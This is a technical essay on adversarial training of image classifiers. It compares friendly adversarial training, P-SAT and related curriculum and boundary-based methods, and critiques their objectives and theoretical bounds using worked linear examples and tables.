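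The example also shows that tau corresponds only loosely to $\rho$. Tau times the step size, which Zhang and colleagues describe as an approximation to $\rho$, is a distance between inputs, while $\rho$ is a difference in loss. When tau is 1, the product is 0.1, but the attack ends at a margin of -0.4. When tau is 0, the product is zero, but the attack ends at -0.1 because its fixed-length steps carry it past the decision boundary. Converting the product to $\rho$ requires multiplying it by the slope of the margin, which is 3 here, and adding the overshoot. In a deep network, the slope varies from image to image and changes during training, so a single tau corresponds to many different values of $\rho$.

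Besides PGD-K-tau, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) tried a search for such points that drops the projection, so that only the step size and the number of steps limit the perturbation. In their conference slides for *Friendly Adversarial Training*, they call their objective a "min-min formulation" and mention finding a better way to realise it as future work. Sitawarin, Chakraborty and Wagner independently proposed a similar early-stopping method in the same year.

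### Why train on milder examples?

For a single input, the results in the table don't justify stopping early. The full attack produces the largest worst margin and also improves the clean margin slightly more (to 0.533, against 0.526 for PGD-4-0). The argument for milder examples depends on cases where inputs from different classes are close together.

A strong attack pushes an input far past the decision boundary, into the region where inputs of another class lie, and pushes inputs of that class in the opposite direction. Zhang and colleagues call this problem cross-over mixture. The network has to fit points from each class that lie in the other's region, which makes training hard and can reduce clean accuracy.

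We can illustrate this by adding a third input to the linear example, at (0.2, 0.8), with label -1 and a clean margin of 0.4.

| | Input with label +1 | Input with label -1 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.2, 0.8) |
| After PGD-4-0 | (0.3, 0.7) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| After full PGD-4 | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.6, 0.4) |

The full attack makes the two inputs swap sides and leaves them further apart than they started. After the early-stopped attack, they have only just passed each other. One weight update averaged over the two fully attacked points lowers the sum of the two clean margins by 0.0101. The same update on the early-stopped points lowers it by 0.0015, so early stopping avoids most of the harm to the clean inputs.

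Early stopping also gives up most of the benefit. The sum of the two worst margins improves by 0.0168 with the full attack and by 0.0025 with early stopping. Both the harm and the benefit shrink by a factor of about 6.7, so early stopping reduces the conflict here without improving the trade-off. This result follows from where the two inputs lie, and a deep network could behave differently.

Zhang and colleagues also argue for consistency between attack and defence. An attacker only needs a wrong prediction, perhaps with some confidence, and gains nothing by raising the loss further, but standard adversarial training keeps raising the loss whatever the network predicts. Their example of an attack with a more limited aim is the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack. In its original form, it looks for a small perturbation that makes the network predict a chosen wrong class, and a constant $\kappa$ sets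 the desired confidence, much as $\rho$ does here.

I find this argument weaker than the first.

The classifier must be right at every point in the ball, because an attacker needs only one error, and correcting a mild error does not correct the worse ones. For example, a classifier can get (0.3, 0.7) right and still misclassify (0.1, 0.9). Friendly adversarial training addresses this by repeating the attack. Once the network classifies the mild point correctly, the next attack on the same image goes past it, so training continues to correct errors until the attack can no longer find one within K steps.

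### The evidence for cross-over mixture

In the linear example, the two balls overlap, so no classifier could be right on every point in both. Real images are not that close together. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) compared every CIFAR-10 training image with its nearest neighbour from a different class. The closest pair was 0.212 apart, measured by the largest difference in any pixel value. Even if an attack with an epsilon of 0.031 moved both images towards each other, they would remain at least 0.150 apart.

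Yang and colleagues also prove that when classes are at least twice epsilon apart, some classifier is right at every point in every ball. This classifier predicts the class nearest to the input. At the usual epsilon, the min-max objective therefore requires no contradictory predictions on these images. But Zhang and colleagues also trained with epsilon up to 0.15, and above 0.106 the balls around the closest pair overlap.

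Zhang and colleagues accept that the mixture may not show up in the pixels, so they look for it in the outputs of the network's inner layers. Their main experiment used a small eight-layer network and two CIFAR-10 classes, bird and deer. After a warm-up on clean images, they introduced versions attacked with PGD-20 and with PGD-20-0, the early-stopped attack with tau set to 0. They plotted the outputs of layers 6, 7 and 8 in two dimensions. The two classes were separate for clean images, heavily mixed for PGD-20, and only slightly mixed for PGD-20-0.

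They found the same pattern in a larger network, WRN-40-4, trained on all ten classes. They plotted three randomly chosen classes (deer, horse and truck) at layers 38, 40 and 41.

How far to trust these plots depends on how they reduce a layer's many output dimensions to two. One set uses principal component analysis (PCA), which projects the outputs onto the two directions in which they vary most. Because the projection is linear, classes that a line separates in the plot are also separable in the full layer. But classes that overlap in the plot may differ along a direction that it leaves out. The PCA plots are therefore better evidence that early-stopped inputs stay separated by class than that fully attacked inputs mix.

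The other set uses t-SNE, a non-linear method that tries to keep neighbouring points close together. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) show in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that these plots do not show how strongly clusters separate. For any clustered dataset, they can construct another with the same t-SNE plots but arbitrarily weak separation. They do this by adding the same constant to every squared distance, which makes all the distances nearly equal in relative terms but leaves the t-SNE output unchanged. Because the order of the distances is preserved, a plot can still contain information about which points are near each other, but it cannot be used to compare how mixed two sets of outputs are. Bergam and colleagues also found that adding a single point to high-dimensional data can make visible clusters disappear from the plot.

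Even perfect plots would not establish that mixing is what makes standard adversarial training difficult, though they would confirm that early stopping produces milder inputs. An ordinarily trained network has almost no robustness, so soon after a warm-up on clean images, PGD-20 should fool it on nearly every image and push the scores far into the wrong class. PGD-20-0 stops at the first error, so a difference between the two sets of outputs near the final layer comes largely from how the attacks work.

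Zhang and colleagues support their claim of mixing only with plots. A more direct test would measure the overlap, for instance by the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the layer outputs, and check whether the overlap predicts the loss of clean accuracy. Some other observations fit their account. For example, when Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, the networks ended up predicting one class for every input, though too little capacity for the task would also explain that failure.

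### Early stopping in TRADES and MART

Both variants of the standard method contain an attack, so Zhang and colleagues could replace it with an early-stopped one and leave the training loss unchanged. In TRADES, the attack still increases the divergence between the outputs at the clean and altered inputs, not the cross-entropy. It has to start with a little random noise because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at the clean input. The original TRADES attack doesn't use the label, but the early-stopped one uses it to decide when to stop.

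The paper's pseudocode computes the cross-entropy term on the attacked input. This appears to be a slip, since the paper's equation and the released code compute it on the clean input, as in TRADES.

The chosen point no longer quite fits the constrained min-min objective. The procedure picks a point at or shortly after the first error along a path that increases the divergence, without comparing its cross-entropy with that of other misclassified points.

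For MART, the attack is PGD-K-tau on the cross-entropy, as in the main method. The weight $1 - p_y(x)$ is meant to strengthen MART's divergence penalty on images that the network misclassifies, but when tau is 0, the penalty nearly vanishes on those images. The early-stopped attack halts immediately on such an image, with only the tiny starting noise added, so the outputs at $x$ and $\tilde{x}$ are almost the same. The divergence is then close to zero, and a large weight makes little difference. The divergence term in TRADES nearly vanishes for the same reason, which leaves only the ordinary loss on the clean image.

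The effect is temporary, because Zhang and colleagues raise tau during training. These are the schedules for their large networks, where an epoch is one pass through the training set:

| Version | Epochs | Tau at the start | Tau rises by 1 after epoch | Final tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly adversarial training | 120 | 0 | 50, 90 | 2 |
| With TRADES | 85 | 0 | 30, 50, 70 | 3 |
| With MART | 90 | 0 | 20, 40, 60, 80 | 4 |

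Friendly adversarial training aims to avoid overwhelming the network at the start. Zhang and colleagues liken it to curriculum learning, which moves from easy examples to hard ones. The examples get somewhat harder even with a fixed tau, because it takes more steps to fool a more robust network. By the end of the MART schedule, four extra steps of 0.007 can move a pixel value by 0.028, almost all of epsilon, so the last attacks are close to full PGD for many images.

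*Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* uses a fixed number of extra steps instead. It combines early stopping with its own method, ARoW, which resembles MART but bases the weight on the attacked input:

$$\ell^{\mathrm{LS}}(f_\theta(x), y) + 2\lambda \, \mathrm{KL}\left(f_\theta(x) \,\|\, f_\theta(\tilde{x})\right)(1 - p_y(\tilde{x}))$$

Here $\ell^{\mathrm{LS}}$ is cross-entropy with label smoothing, which shifts a little of the target probability from the correct class to the others. The attack takes two more steps after the first error if the step limit allows, so images that start out misclassified are still perturbed and the penalty on them does not disappear.

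## Is an early-stopped attack a minimisation or a limited maximisation?

Friendly adversarial training looks for the lowest loss among the points that the network gets wrong. *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through Progressive Hardening* (Sitawarin, Chakraborty and Wagner, 2020) derives almost the same attack from a maximisation. It maximises the loss, as the standard method does, but limits how wrong the network may be at the chosen point. The paper first called this method adversarial training with early stopping (ATES). Its 2021 revision renamed the framework smoothed adversarial training (SAT) and this method P-SAT, after the probability that it limits.

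### A maximisation with a limit

P-SAT measures difficulty by the gap between the most probable wrong class and the correct class:

$$\psi(x') = \max_{k \ne y} p_k(x') - p_y(x')$$

The gap runs from -1 to 1 and is positive when the prediction is wrong. The objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x_i)} \ell(f_\theta(x'), y_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \psi(x') \le \lambda$$

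When λ is 0, the attack may go as far as the decision boundary but not beyond it. When λ is 1, this limit no longer restricts the attack, and the objective is the standard min-max one. Training raises λ from 0 to 1. In one schedule, λ stays at 0 for 30 epochs and then rises steadily to 1 by epoch 70 of 100. In another, it rises by 1/3 at each of three chosen epochs.

The attack is ordinary PGD with one extra check. Before each step, the algorithm computes the gap for every image in the batch and moves only the images whose gap is still at or below λ. An image whose gap exceeds λ stays where it is for the rest of the attack.

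### The capped loss

With two classes, the probabilities add up to 1, so the gap equals $1 - 2p_y$. Limiting the gap is then the same as limiting the loss:

$$\psi(x') \le \lambda \iff p_y(x') \ge \frac{1-\lambda}{2} \iff \ell(f_\theta(x'), y) \le -\log\frac{1-\lambda}{2}$$

As long as the ball contains at least one point within the limit, the constrained maximum has the same value as an unconstrained maximum of a capped loss:

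$$\max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} \min\left\{ \ell(f_\theta(x'), y), \; -\log\frac{1-\lambda}{2} \right\}$$

The cap is 0.693 at λ = 0, 1.099 at one third and 1.792 at two thirds, and it disappears at λ = 1.

Sitawarin and colleagues prove that PGD solves the capped problem if it stops as soon as the loss reaches the cap. If the ball contains points whose loss is at or above the cap, they all have the same capped loss, so the first one PGD finds is as good as any other. If it contains none, the cap has no effect and the problem is the usual maximisation, which PGD solves as well as it usually does.

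The linear example, with weights (2, -1), a step size of 0.1 and at most four steps, shows what the attack returns for small values of λ:

| λ | Cap on the loss | Steps taken | Loss at the training input | Same input as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 2 | 0.744 | PGD-4-0 |
| 0.1 | 0.799 | 3 | 0.913 | PGD-4-1 |
| 0.2 | 0.916 | 4 | 1.103 | Full PGD-4 |

In every row, the training input is past the cap because steps of fixed length overshoot it. The stopped attack therefore solves the capped problem exactly but exceeds the original limit on the gap, usually by a little.

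P-SAT applies the cap only in the attack and updates the weights on the ordinary loss at the stopped input. If training minimised the capped loss, an image whose attack reached the cap would contribute a constant, with a gradient of zero, and the network would learn nothing from it. P-SAT's update works in the linear example, but the usual justification doesn't cover it. Mądry and colleagues use Danskin's theorem to treat the attacked input as fixed, which requires a search region that does not depend on the weights. The perturbation ball meets that condition, whereas the set of points with a gap below λ changes with every update. The constrained min-min objective has the same problem, since its constraint also depends on the network's predictions.

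### More than two classes

With three or more classes, the gap no longer determines the loss. Suppose λ is 0.1 and PGD reaches a point where the correct class has probability 0.40 and the wrong classes have 0.55 and 0.05. The gap is 0.15, which exceeds λ, so the attack stops at a loss of 0.916. Another point in the ball might have probability 0.30 for the correct class and 0.36 and 0.34 for the wrong ones. Its gap of 0.06 is within the limit, but its loss is 1.204. The attack would then have stopped at a point outside the limit even though a point within it has a higher loss.

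In the derivation, the fixed cap becomes $-\log(\max_{k \ne y} p_k(x') - \lambda)$, which changes with the input $x'$. Sitawarin and colleagues judge this too hard to optimise in a few PGD steps, so they treat the cap as a constant when computing gradients and recompute its value at each step. They call the result a heuristic.

### Where the two descriptions agree

The probability version of the constrained min-min objective requires the same gap to be at least ρ and takes the point where the correct class is most probable, whereas P-SAT requires the gap to be at most λ and takes the point where the correct class is least probable. With two classes and ρ = λ, both rules choose points where the gap equals the limit if the ball contains points with gaps on both sides of it. If the gap is below the limit everywhere in the ball, both choose the highest-loss point.

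The two objectives differ on images that the network misclassifies so badly that every point in the ball is over the limit. The minimisation then selects the lowest-loss point, which is easier to classify than the clean image, while the limited maximisation has no permitted point. In practice neither attack searches for an easier point. P-SAT leaves the image at its random starting point, and the early-stopped attack does the same when tau is 0.

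With ten classes, the two objectives can select very different inputs even when ρ and λ are both close to zero. The limited maximisation selects the correctly classified input with the highest loss, which can be as high as 2.30 if all ten classes are equally probable. The minimisation selects the misclassified input with the lowest loss, which can be just above 0.69 if the correct class and a single wrong class split the probability almost equally. A particular ball may contain neither extreme, but the two objectives still favour opposite ends of the range of losses along the decision boundary.

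PGD follows the gradient and stops after it crosses the decision boundary, without searching for a minimum or a maximum. When λ = 0 and tau = 0, the two algorithms have the same stopping rule, so they return the same input if they also share a starting point and step size. We therefore can't tell from the code which description is right. Both are correct for two classes, apart from the overshoot past the boundary, and approximate for more than two.

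The practical differences come from how each method lets the attack go further:

| | Friendly adversarial training | P-SAT |
|---|---|---|
| Limit after the first error | A number of extra steps, tau | A probability gap, λ |
| Schedule on large networks | Tau rises from 0 to 2, out of 10 steps | λ rises from 0 to 1 |
| Attack at the end of training | Still stops early | Full PGD |

A step count and a probability limit can stop the attack at different points when the network is confident. In the linear example, tau = 1 and λ = 0.1 gave the same input with the original weights. Multiplying those weights by ten changes no prediction, but each step now lowers the margin by 3 instead of 0.3. The first wrong prediction still comes at the second step, where the margin is -1 and the gap is 0.46. With λ = 0.1 the attack stops there, at a loss of 1.31. With tau = 1 it takes another step, to a margin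 of -4 and a loss of 4.02.

The most important difference, shown in the last row of the table, is that P-SAT uses milder examples as a route to the standard objective, whereas friendly adversarial training changes the objective and never fully returns to the standard one. Concerns about networks trained only on weak attacks therefore apply more directly to friendly adversarial training. They can also apply to P-SAT, because Sitawarin and colleagues keep the checkpoint with the best robust validation accuracy, which may come from before λ reaches 1.

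### Steps, convergence and radius

Both methods belong to a family that weakens the training attack, often as a form of curriculum learning. Methods in this family control different quantities, some of which are poor measures of how mild an example is.

*Curriculum Adversarial Training* (Cai and colleagues, 2018) increases the number of PGD steps during training. It starts with clean images, moves on to a one-step attack, and adds a step whenever accuracy on held-out images has not improved for ten epochs. The step size is larger when there are fewer steps, so even the one-step attack can move a pixel value by the full epsilon. In the linear example, one such step reaches the same corner, (0.1, 0.9), as four smaller steps. Using fewer steps therefore makes the search cruder without keeping the input close to the decision boundary.

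The basic curriculum shortened training without increasing robustness. Cai and colleagues attributed the lack of improvement to forgetting, because the network became vulnerable to weaker attacks again once training moved on to stronger ones. To counter this, they mixed attacks of different strengths within a batch and quantised the inputs, and they reported that worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 46.18% to 69.27%. That figure is unreliable, since Sitawarin and colleagues found gradient masking in the method, which they excluded from their comparison.

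Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, also objected to counting steps, because extra steps can overshoot and the same number of steps leaves some images much closer to the maximum than others. Their dynamic adversarial training measures directly how much of the maximisation remains to be done:

$$c(x') = \max_{z \in B_\epsilon(x)} (z - x') \cdot \nabla \ell(x') = \epsilon \|\nabla \ell(x')\|_1 - (x' - x) \cdot \nabla \ell(x')$$

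The value $c$ is the amount by which the loss could still rise inside the ball if the gradient stayed constant. It is zero when the gradient vanishes, or when every pixel value is at the edge of the ball in the direction that raises the loss. PGD stops on an image once $c$ falls below a threshold. On CIFAR-10 the threshold starts at 0.5 and falls to zero by epoch 100 of 120, so training again ends with the full attack.

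This is also early stopping, but it can shorten the attacks on easy images rather than hard ones. Along the attack on (0.5, 0.5) in the linear example, $c$ falls from 0.453 through 0.405, 0.315 and 0.180 to zero, so a threshold of 0.2 allows three steps. The easier input (1.2, 0.4), which the classifier gets right with a margin of 2.0, has a small gradient, and $c$ is already 0.139 after one step, so the attack stops there. PGD-4-0 instead takes two steps on the hard input and four on the easy one.

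The evidence for starting with weak attacks is better here. Wang, Ma and colleagues replaced PGD with one-step FGSM for the first 20 epochs only, and the final network was more robust than with PGD throughout. On a wide residual network, their full method reached 48.70% accuracy under PGD-20 and 85.03% on clean data. Standard adversarial training reached 45.8% and 87.3%, and the curriculum of step counts reached 46.06% and 77.43%. They also prove that training converges, up to an error that grows with the remaining value of $c$. This result supports a small threshold late in training, but not a large one at the start.

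A third quantity is the radius of the ball. The simplest version uses the same epsilon for all images and raises it during training. The 2022 paper *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* does this with two-step attacks. Training with these attacks would otherwise become unstable towards the end. With a rising epsilon, robust accuracy at the last epoch was within 0.1 percentage points of its value at the best epoch.

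Other methods give each image its own radius. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman, 2019) tests a slightly larger radius for each image in every epoch. The method keeps the larger radius if the network still classifies the attacked image correctly, and shrinks the radius if PGD succeeds even at the current size. If the network misclassifies the original image, it trains on that image without an attack. The radius settles near the distance to the decision boundary, so on hard images the method resembles P-SAT with λ fixed at 0. Customised adversarial training, by Cheng and colleagues, does too. Easy images can get a radius above the usual 8/255, which neither early-stopping method allows.

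Their reason for small radii is that balls around images of different classes overlap, for example when a slightly altered bird looks like a deer. Yang and colleagues found no such overlap between CIFAR-10 training images at the usual epsilon, but ambiguous images could still exist outside the dataset.

On a wide residual network, Balaji and colleagues raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.85% to 91.34%, and accuracy under PGD-1000 from 44.84% to 46.54%. The drawback is clearer on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. A ResNet-50 gained almost 12 points of clean accuracy, from 50.99% to 62.71%, but its accuracy under attacks of size 16/255, the radius used in standard training, fell from 35.82% to 22.72%. Shrinking the radius on hard images during training makes the network less robust to full-size attacks on those images.

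### Training at the decision boundary

In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) use the distance to the decision boundary as the objective. For each correctly classified image, they run PGD, then search along the line from the original to the attacked image for the point where the prediction changes. They train on this boundary point if it is within a chosen distance of the original, and add an ordinary loss on clean images. Without the clean loss, the network's loss became so flat around each image that PGD had trouble finding the boundary.

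Lowering the loss at the nearest misclassified point, with a suitable step size, provably moves the boundary further from the image. This result partly justifies P-SAT and friendly adversarial training, which Danskin's theorem does not cover. Both methods update the weights at a point near the boundary, and the result gives a reason why this should help even though the loss there stays roughly constant from one attack to the next. However, it applies only to the nearest misclassified point, and PGD may cross the boundary somewhere else.

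The same analysis shows that standard adversarial training with a fixed epsilon increases a lower bound on an image's distance to the boundary if epsilon is smaller than that distance. If epsilon is larger, training increases only an upper bound, and the distance itself may shrink. In a test on 500 CIFAR-10 training images, Ding and colleagues found that standard training made easy images safer than necessary and left many hard ones almost unprotected. They measured straight-line (Euclidean) distance instead of the largest pixel change. After standard training with a radius of 2.5, 37.8% of the images were within 0.05 of the boundary, compared with 20.4% after training with their own method.

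However, better balance did not bring higher robust accuracy at the usual epsilon. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024), which assigns radii by a fixed formula instead of a search, notes that MMA did not beat standard adversarial training under AutoAttack.

With all the methods in place, the main division is between those that use a weaker attack temporarily and those that keep it:

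| Method | Quantity it controls | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Curriculum adversarial training | Number of PGD steps | Strongest attack chosen |
| Dynamic adversarial training | Convergence criterion $c$ | Full PGD |
| P-SAT | Probability gap | Full PGD |
| Instance adaptive training | Radius for each image | Near the boundary |
| MMA | Radius for each image | On the boundary, up to a maximum distance |
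| Friendly adversarial training | Steps after the first error | A few steps past the boundary |

Zhang and colleagues see not having to schedule the difficulty as an advantage, although they do schedule tau on large networks. P-SAT's examples also get harder during training when λ is fixed at any value below 1.

### When a mild start makes a difference

Raising epsilon gradually at the start of training helps most when the target epsilon is large. With epsilon at 24/255 on CIFAR-10, Ding and colleagues found that standard adversarial training failed, reaching only 10.90% clean accuracy. Raising epsilon from zero over the first 50 epochs gave 58.36% clean accuracy and 41.13% accuracy under attacks of size 8/255. When the target was 8/255, the same ramp barely changed robust accuracy, which was 46.19% with it and 46.47% without.

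Sitawarin and colleagues report a similar pattern on MNIST. At an epsilon of 0.45, standard adversarial training produced a network that gave the same output for every image, and changing the optimiser, the learning rate or the random seed did not fix this. P-SAT reached 97.87% clean accuracy and dynamic adversarial training 97.98%. On CIFAR-10 at 24/255, standard adversarial training did not fail in this way, and P-SAT raised clean accuracy from 41.68% to 52.58% with some loss of robust accuracy. They expect little benefit at small epsilon, since the attack rarely needs to stop early.

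The proposed explanation is that a milder attack leads training to flatter regions of the loss, where small changes in the weights matter less, and that networks from such regions generalise better. P-SAT did end in flatter regions than standard adversarial training and even H-SAT, a sister method that measures difficulty by estimated curvature and takes about 50% more computation than standard adversarial training.

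The link to generalisation is weaker. The gap between training and test robust accuracy was 2.42 percentage points for standard training, 2.33 for P-SAT and 2.08 for H-SAT, with uncertainties of about 0.2. P-SAT's improvement is well within the uncertainty, and the flattest method did not have the smallest gap.

More recent work has not settled how much a curriculum adds at the usual settings. *Ignition Phase* (2025), whose method begins with ordinary training before adversarial training, cites a theory by Shi and Liu that bounds the expected adversarial error of a curriculum. But its preliminary tests under standardised evaluation gave less clear-cut results than earlier claims that curricula are broadly superior would suggest. This is consistent with the older experiments, where the large gains came in settings where standard adversarial training had failed.

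## Does the theory justify training on milder examples?

The theory only partly justifies training on milder examples. Zhang and colleagues support friendly adversarial training with an upper bound on the robust error, which is the share of inputs whose perturbation ball contains a misclassified point. The bound is valid, so a network with a low enough training loss would be robust. But it gives no reason to expect mild examples to produce a more robust network than harsh ones. The objective is also flawed because, with two classes and an exact search, its value does not depend on the weights for most of the images whose predicted class an attacker can change. Training makes progress on those images only because the algorithm does not follow the objective exactly.

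### The upper bound

Theorem 1 of Zhang and colleagues applies to any classifier, any data distribution and any surrogate loss that is never below the 0-1 loss. It bounds the robust error by two averages over the data:

$$R_{\mathrm{rob}} \le \mathbb{E}\,\ell(f(X), Y) + \mathbb{E}\,\ell^*(X, Y)$$

The first is the ordinary loss on clean inputs. The second depends on what the ball contains:

$$\ell^*(X, Y) = \begin{cases} \text{lowest loss among the misclassified points} + \rho, & \text{if there are any} \\ \text{highest loss in the ball}, & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

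Cross-entropy with natural logarithms is not quite an upper bound on the 0-1 loss, because a two-class point just on the wrong side of the decision boundary has a cross-entropy of about 0.693 and a 0-1 loss of 1. Dividing cross-entropy by log 2 makes it an upper bound for any number of classes. At a misclassified point, some wrong class is at least as probable as the correct one, so the correct class has a probability of at most one half and the rescaled loss is at least 1.

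The main idea of the theorem is that every misclassified point has a loss of at least 1. Even if we use only the lowest of these losses for each vulnerable input, their sum is at least the number of vulnerable inputs. The lowest loss in the whole ball doesn't guarantee this, since it can be below 1, as in the linear example, where it is only 0.24 after rescaling.

The proof starts from the identity behind TRADES, which splits the robust error into the clean error and the boundary error:

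$$R_{\mathrm{rob}} = R_{\mathrm{nat}} + R_{\mathrm{bdy}} \le \mathbb{E}\,\ell(f(X), Y) + R_{\mathrm{bdy}} \le \mathbb{E}\,\ell(f(X), Y) + R_{\mathrm{rob}} \le \mathbb{E}\,\ell(f(X), Y) + \mathbb{E}\,\ell^*(X, Y)$$

The first inequality replaces the clean error with the clean loss. The second uses the fact that a network that classifies the clean input correctly but predicts a different label at a nearby point misclassifies that point. (Zhang and colleagues justify this step with an equation between events that is not true in general, but the inequality still holds.) The last inequality is the main idea above.

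### The clean loss is unnecessary

After the second inequality, the right-hand side contains the robust error itself. At that point the proof has shown only that the robust error is at most the robust error plus something non-negative. All the content is in the last step, which gives a simpler and stronger result:

$$R_{\mathrm{rob}} \le \mathbb{E}\,\ell^*(X, Y)$$

For the input (0.5, 0.5) in the linear example, the rescaled clean loss is 0.68, and the second term is 1.1 if $\rho$ is 0.1. Their sum, 1.78, is the theorem's bound on an error of 1, though the second term alone already exceeds that error. Zhang and colleagues call their bound tight, but the clean-loss term loosens it for every network with a non-zero clean loss.

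Dropping the clean-loss term from the bound strengthens the theoretical case for friendly adversarial training. The method's main version never computes the clean loss, so it does not minimise the bound as printed. It comes much closer to minimising the second term, which is a valid bound by itself.

The theorem's bound and the training objective still use $\rho$ differently. The bound adds $\rho$ to the lowest loss among all misclassified points, whereas the objective uses $\rho$ to exclude points that are only slightly misclassified. The objective is also a valid bound. If the ball contains only slightly misclassified points, the method uses the highest loss in the ball instead, which is then at least 1 after rescaling.

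### Finding the misclassified point

The bound assumes that the search finds a misclassified point whenever one exists, which PGD does not guarantee. Suppose PGD ends at a correctly classified point with a margin of 2, while the ball contains a misclassified point elsewhere. The image then contributes 0.18 to the computed average instead of at least 1, so the average may fall below the true robust error.

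Full PGD has the same weakness, and stopping early does not make it worse. Any misclassified point is enough for the bound, whether or not it has the lowest loss. If the two attacks start from the same point and take the same steps, the early-stopped one finds an error whenever the full one does. However, the weight update lowers the loss only at the inputs that the attack returns. Training can therefore reduce the computed average either by removing errors or by making them harder for PGD to find, and the theorem does not distinguish between the two.

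The theorem also concerns averages over the whole data distribution, while training uses a finite set of images. Zhang and colleagues label the second term "for robust test accuracy", but the proof doesn't connect training performance with test performance. They list generalisation from training to test data as a topic for further research.

### A smaller bound can prefer a less robust network

Zhang and colleagues present their bound as an improvement on one that uses the highest loss regardless of what the network predicts. Replacing the maximum with a minimum usually gives a smaller value, but the added $\rho$ can make it larger. For example, if the worst margin in a ball is -0.05, the highest rescaled loss is 1.04, while their term is 1.10 with $\rho = 0.1$.

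The comparison is cleaner for the capped loss, which counts the highest loss in the ball only up to a limit $c$. With two classes and $c$ at least log 2, every input satisfies

$$\mathbb{1}\{\text{the ball contains an error}\} \;\le\; \frac{\min\{L, c\}}{\log 2} \;\le\; \frac{L}{\log 2}, \qquad L = \max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} \ell(f_\theta(x'), y)$$

If the ball contains an error, $L$ and $c$ are both at least log 2, so the middle quantity is at least 1. If it contains none, the left-hand inequality holds because the left side is 0 and the losses are positive. The right-hand inequality holds because capping a loss never increases it. Sitawarin, Chakraborty and Wagner (2021) point out this inequality for their own objective in *SAT*, the revised version of their paper. Averaging over the data preserves this order for the robust error, the average capped loss and the average full loss.

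The capped loss is therefore at least as close to the robust error as the full loss is, which makes it a better certificate for a fixed network. It may be a better or worse training objective, because training compares different networks, and the network with the smallest bound may not have the smallest error.

Suppose training has to choose between three classifiers, and there are four inputs. The cap is log 2, and both losses are averages after rescaling:

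| Classifier | Worst margins in the four balls | Robust error | Capped loss | Full loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | -5, 3, 3, 3 | 25% | 0.30 | 1.86 |
| B | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0% | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| C | -0.1, -0.1, 3, 3 | 50% | 0.54 | 0.57 |

The capped loss is lowest for A and the full loss is lowest for C, so minimizing either one fails to select the fully robust classifier B. The full loss correctly ranks B above A, but the capped loss ranks A first because the cap limits the penalty for A's very bad margin on one input. That same margin makes the full loss rank A below C, even though C has twice as many errors, while the capped loss ranks these two correctly.

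Only experiments can show which situation is more common on real images. With more than two classes, the full loss can also be high on inputs the network classifies correctly. Because of this mismatch, *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) proposes separate objectives for the attacker and the defender.

### The lowest permitted loss is a constant

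The derivation below is not in Zhang and colleagues' paper or the other works cited here. It needs only their definitions and four assumptions: there are two classes, the loss is logistic, the inner search is exact, and the network's scores change continuously with the input, as they do in ordinary networks.

Let $m_{\mathrm{low}}$ and $m_{\mathrm{high}}$ be the lowest and highest margins in the ball. If $-\rho$ lies strictly between them, some point in the ball has a margin of exactly $-\rho$, because the ball is connected and the margin cannot jump. This is the highest margin, and so the lowest loss, that the constraint permits. The search therefore picks such a point, and the loss there is

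$$\log(1 + e^{\rho})$$

The weights do not appear in this expression. A small change in the weights shifts $m_{\mathrm{low}}$ and $m_{\mathrm{high}}$ slightly but leaves $-\rho$ between them, so the lowest permitted loss stays the same and its gradient with respect to the weights is zero.

Including the other two cases, the value of the inner problem is

$$V(\theta) = \log(1 + e^{-\mu}), \qquad \mu = \mathrm{median}\{m_{\mathrm{low}}, \, -\rho, \, m_{\mathrm{high}}\}$$

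When every margin in the ball is above $-\rho$, the median is $m_{\mathrm{low}}$ and the method behaves like standard adversarial training. When every margin is below $-\rho$, the median is $m_{\mathrm{high}}$ and training improves the best point in a ball where every point is misclassified. When the ball has margins on both sides of $-\rho$, the objective is flat. If the loss is capped at $\log(1+e^\rho)$, $V$ always lies between the capped loss and the full loss, inclusive, and it exceeds the capped loss only when every margin in the ball is below $-\rho$.

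With more classes, the value is no longer exactly constant. Let $m$ be the margin at a point and $r$ the total probability of all classes other than the correct one and its strongest rival. Then

$$\ell = \log(1 + e^{-m}) - \log(1 - r)$$

If the chosen point has a margin of $-\rho$, the first term is fixed and the weights can change the loss only through $r$. At $r = 0.1$, the second term is just 0.105. Lowering this term reduces the probability assigned to the other wrong classes, which does not by itself move the decision boundary.

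The flat region covers the images that matter most at the start of training. Tao and colleagues' measurements on an ordinary ResNet-18 imply that practically every ball contained both inputs the network classified correctly and inputs it misclassified. In the two-class case, with a small $\rho$, exact gradient descent on the constrained min-min objective would hardly change the network's weights.

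### Why the algorithm still learns

Friendly adversarial training avoids the zero gradient by holding the chosen input fixed during the weight update. The loss at a fixed input depends on the weights, and lowering it usually raises the margin at that input. If the old input no longer satisfies the constraint after the update, the next search returns a new input with the same loss the old one had before the update.

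The linear example shows this over several updates. The table assumes that $\rho$ is 0.1, the learning rate is 0.1, and the search follows PGD's path from (0.5, 0.5) but stops exactly at a margin of -0.1:

| Weight updates | Distance from original to chosen input | Loss at chosen input | Worst margin in the ball | Highest loss in the ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.744 | -0.700 | 1.103 |
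| 5 | 0.254 | 0.744 | -0.522 | 0.988 |
| 10 | 0.315 | 0.744 | -0.333 | 0.873 |
| 15 | 0.388 | 0.744 | -0.130 | 0.760 |
| 16 | 0.400 | 0.738 | -0.087 | 0.738 |

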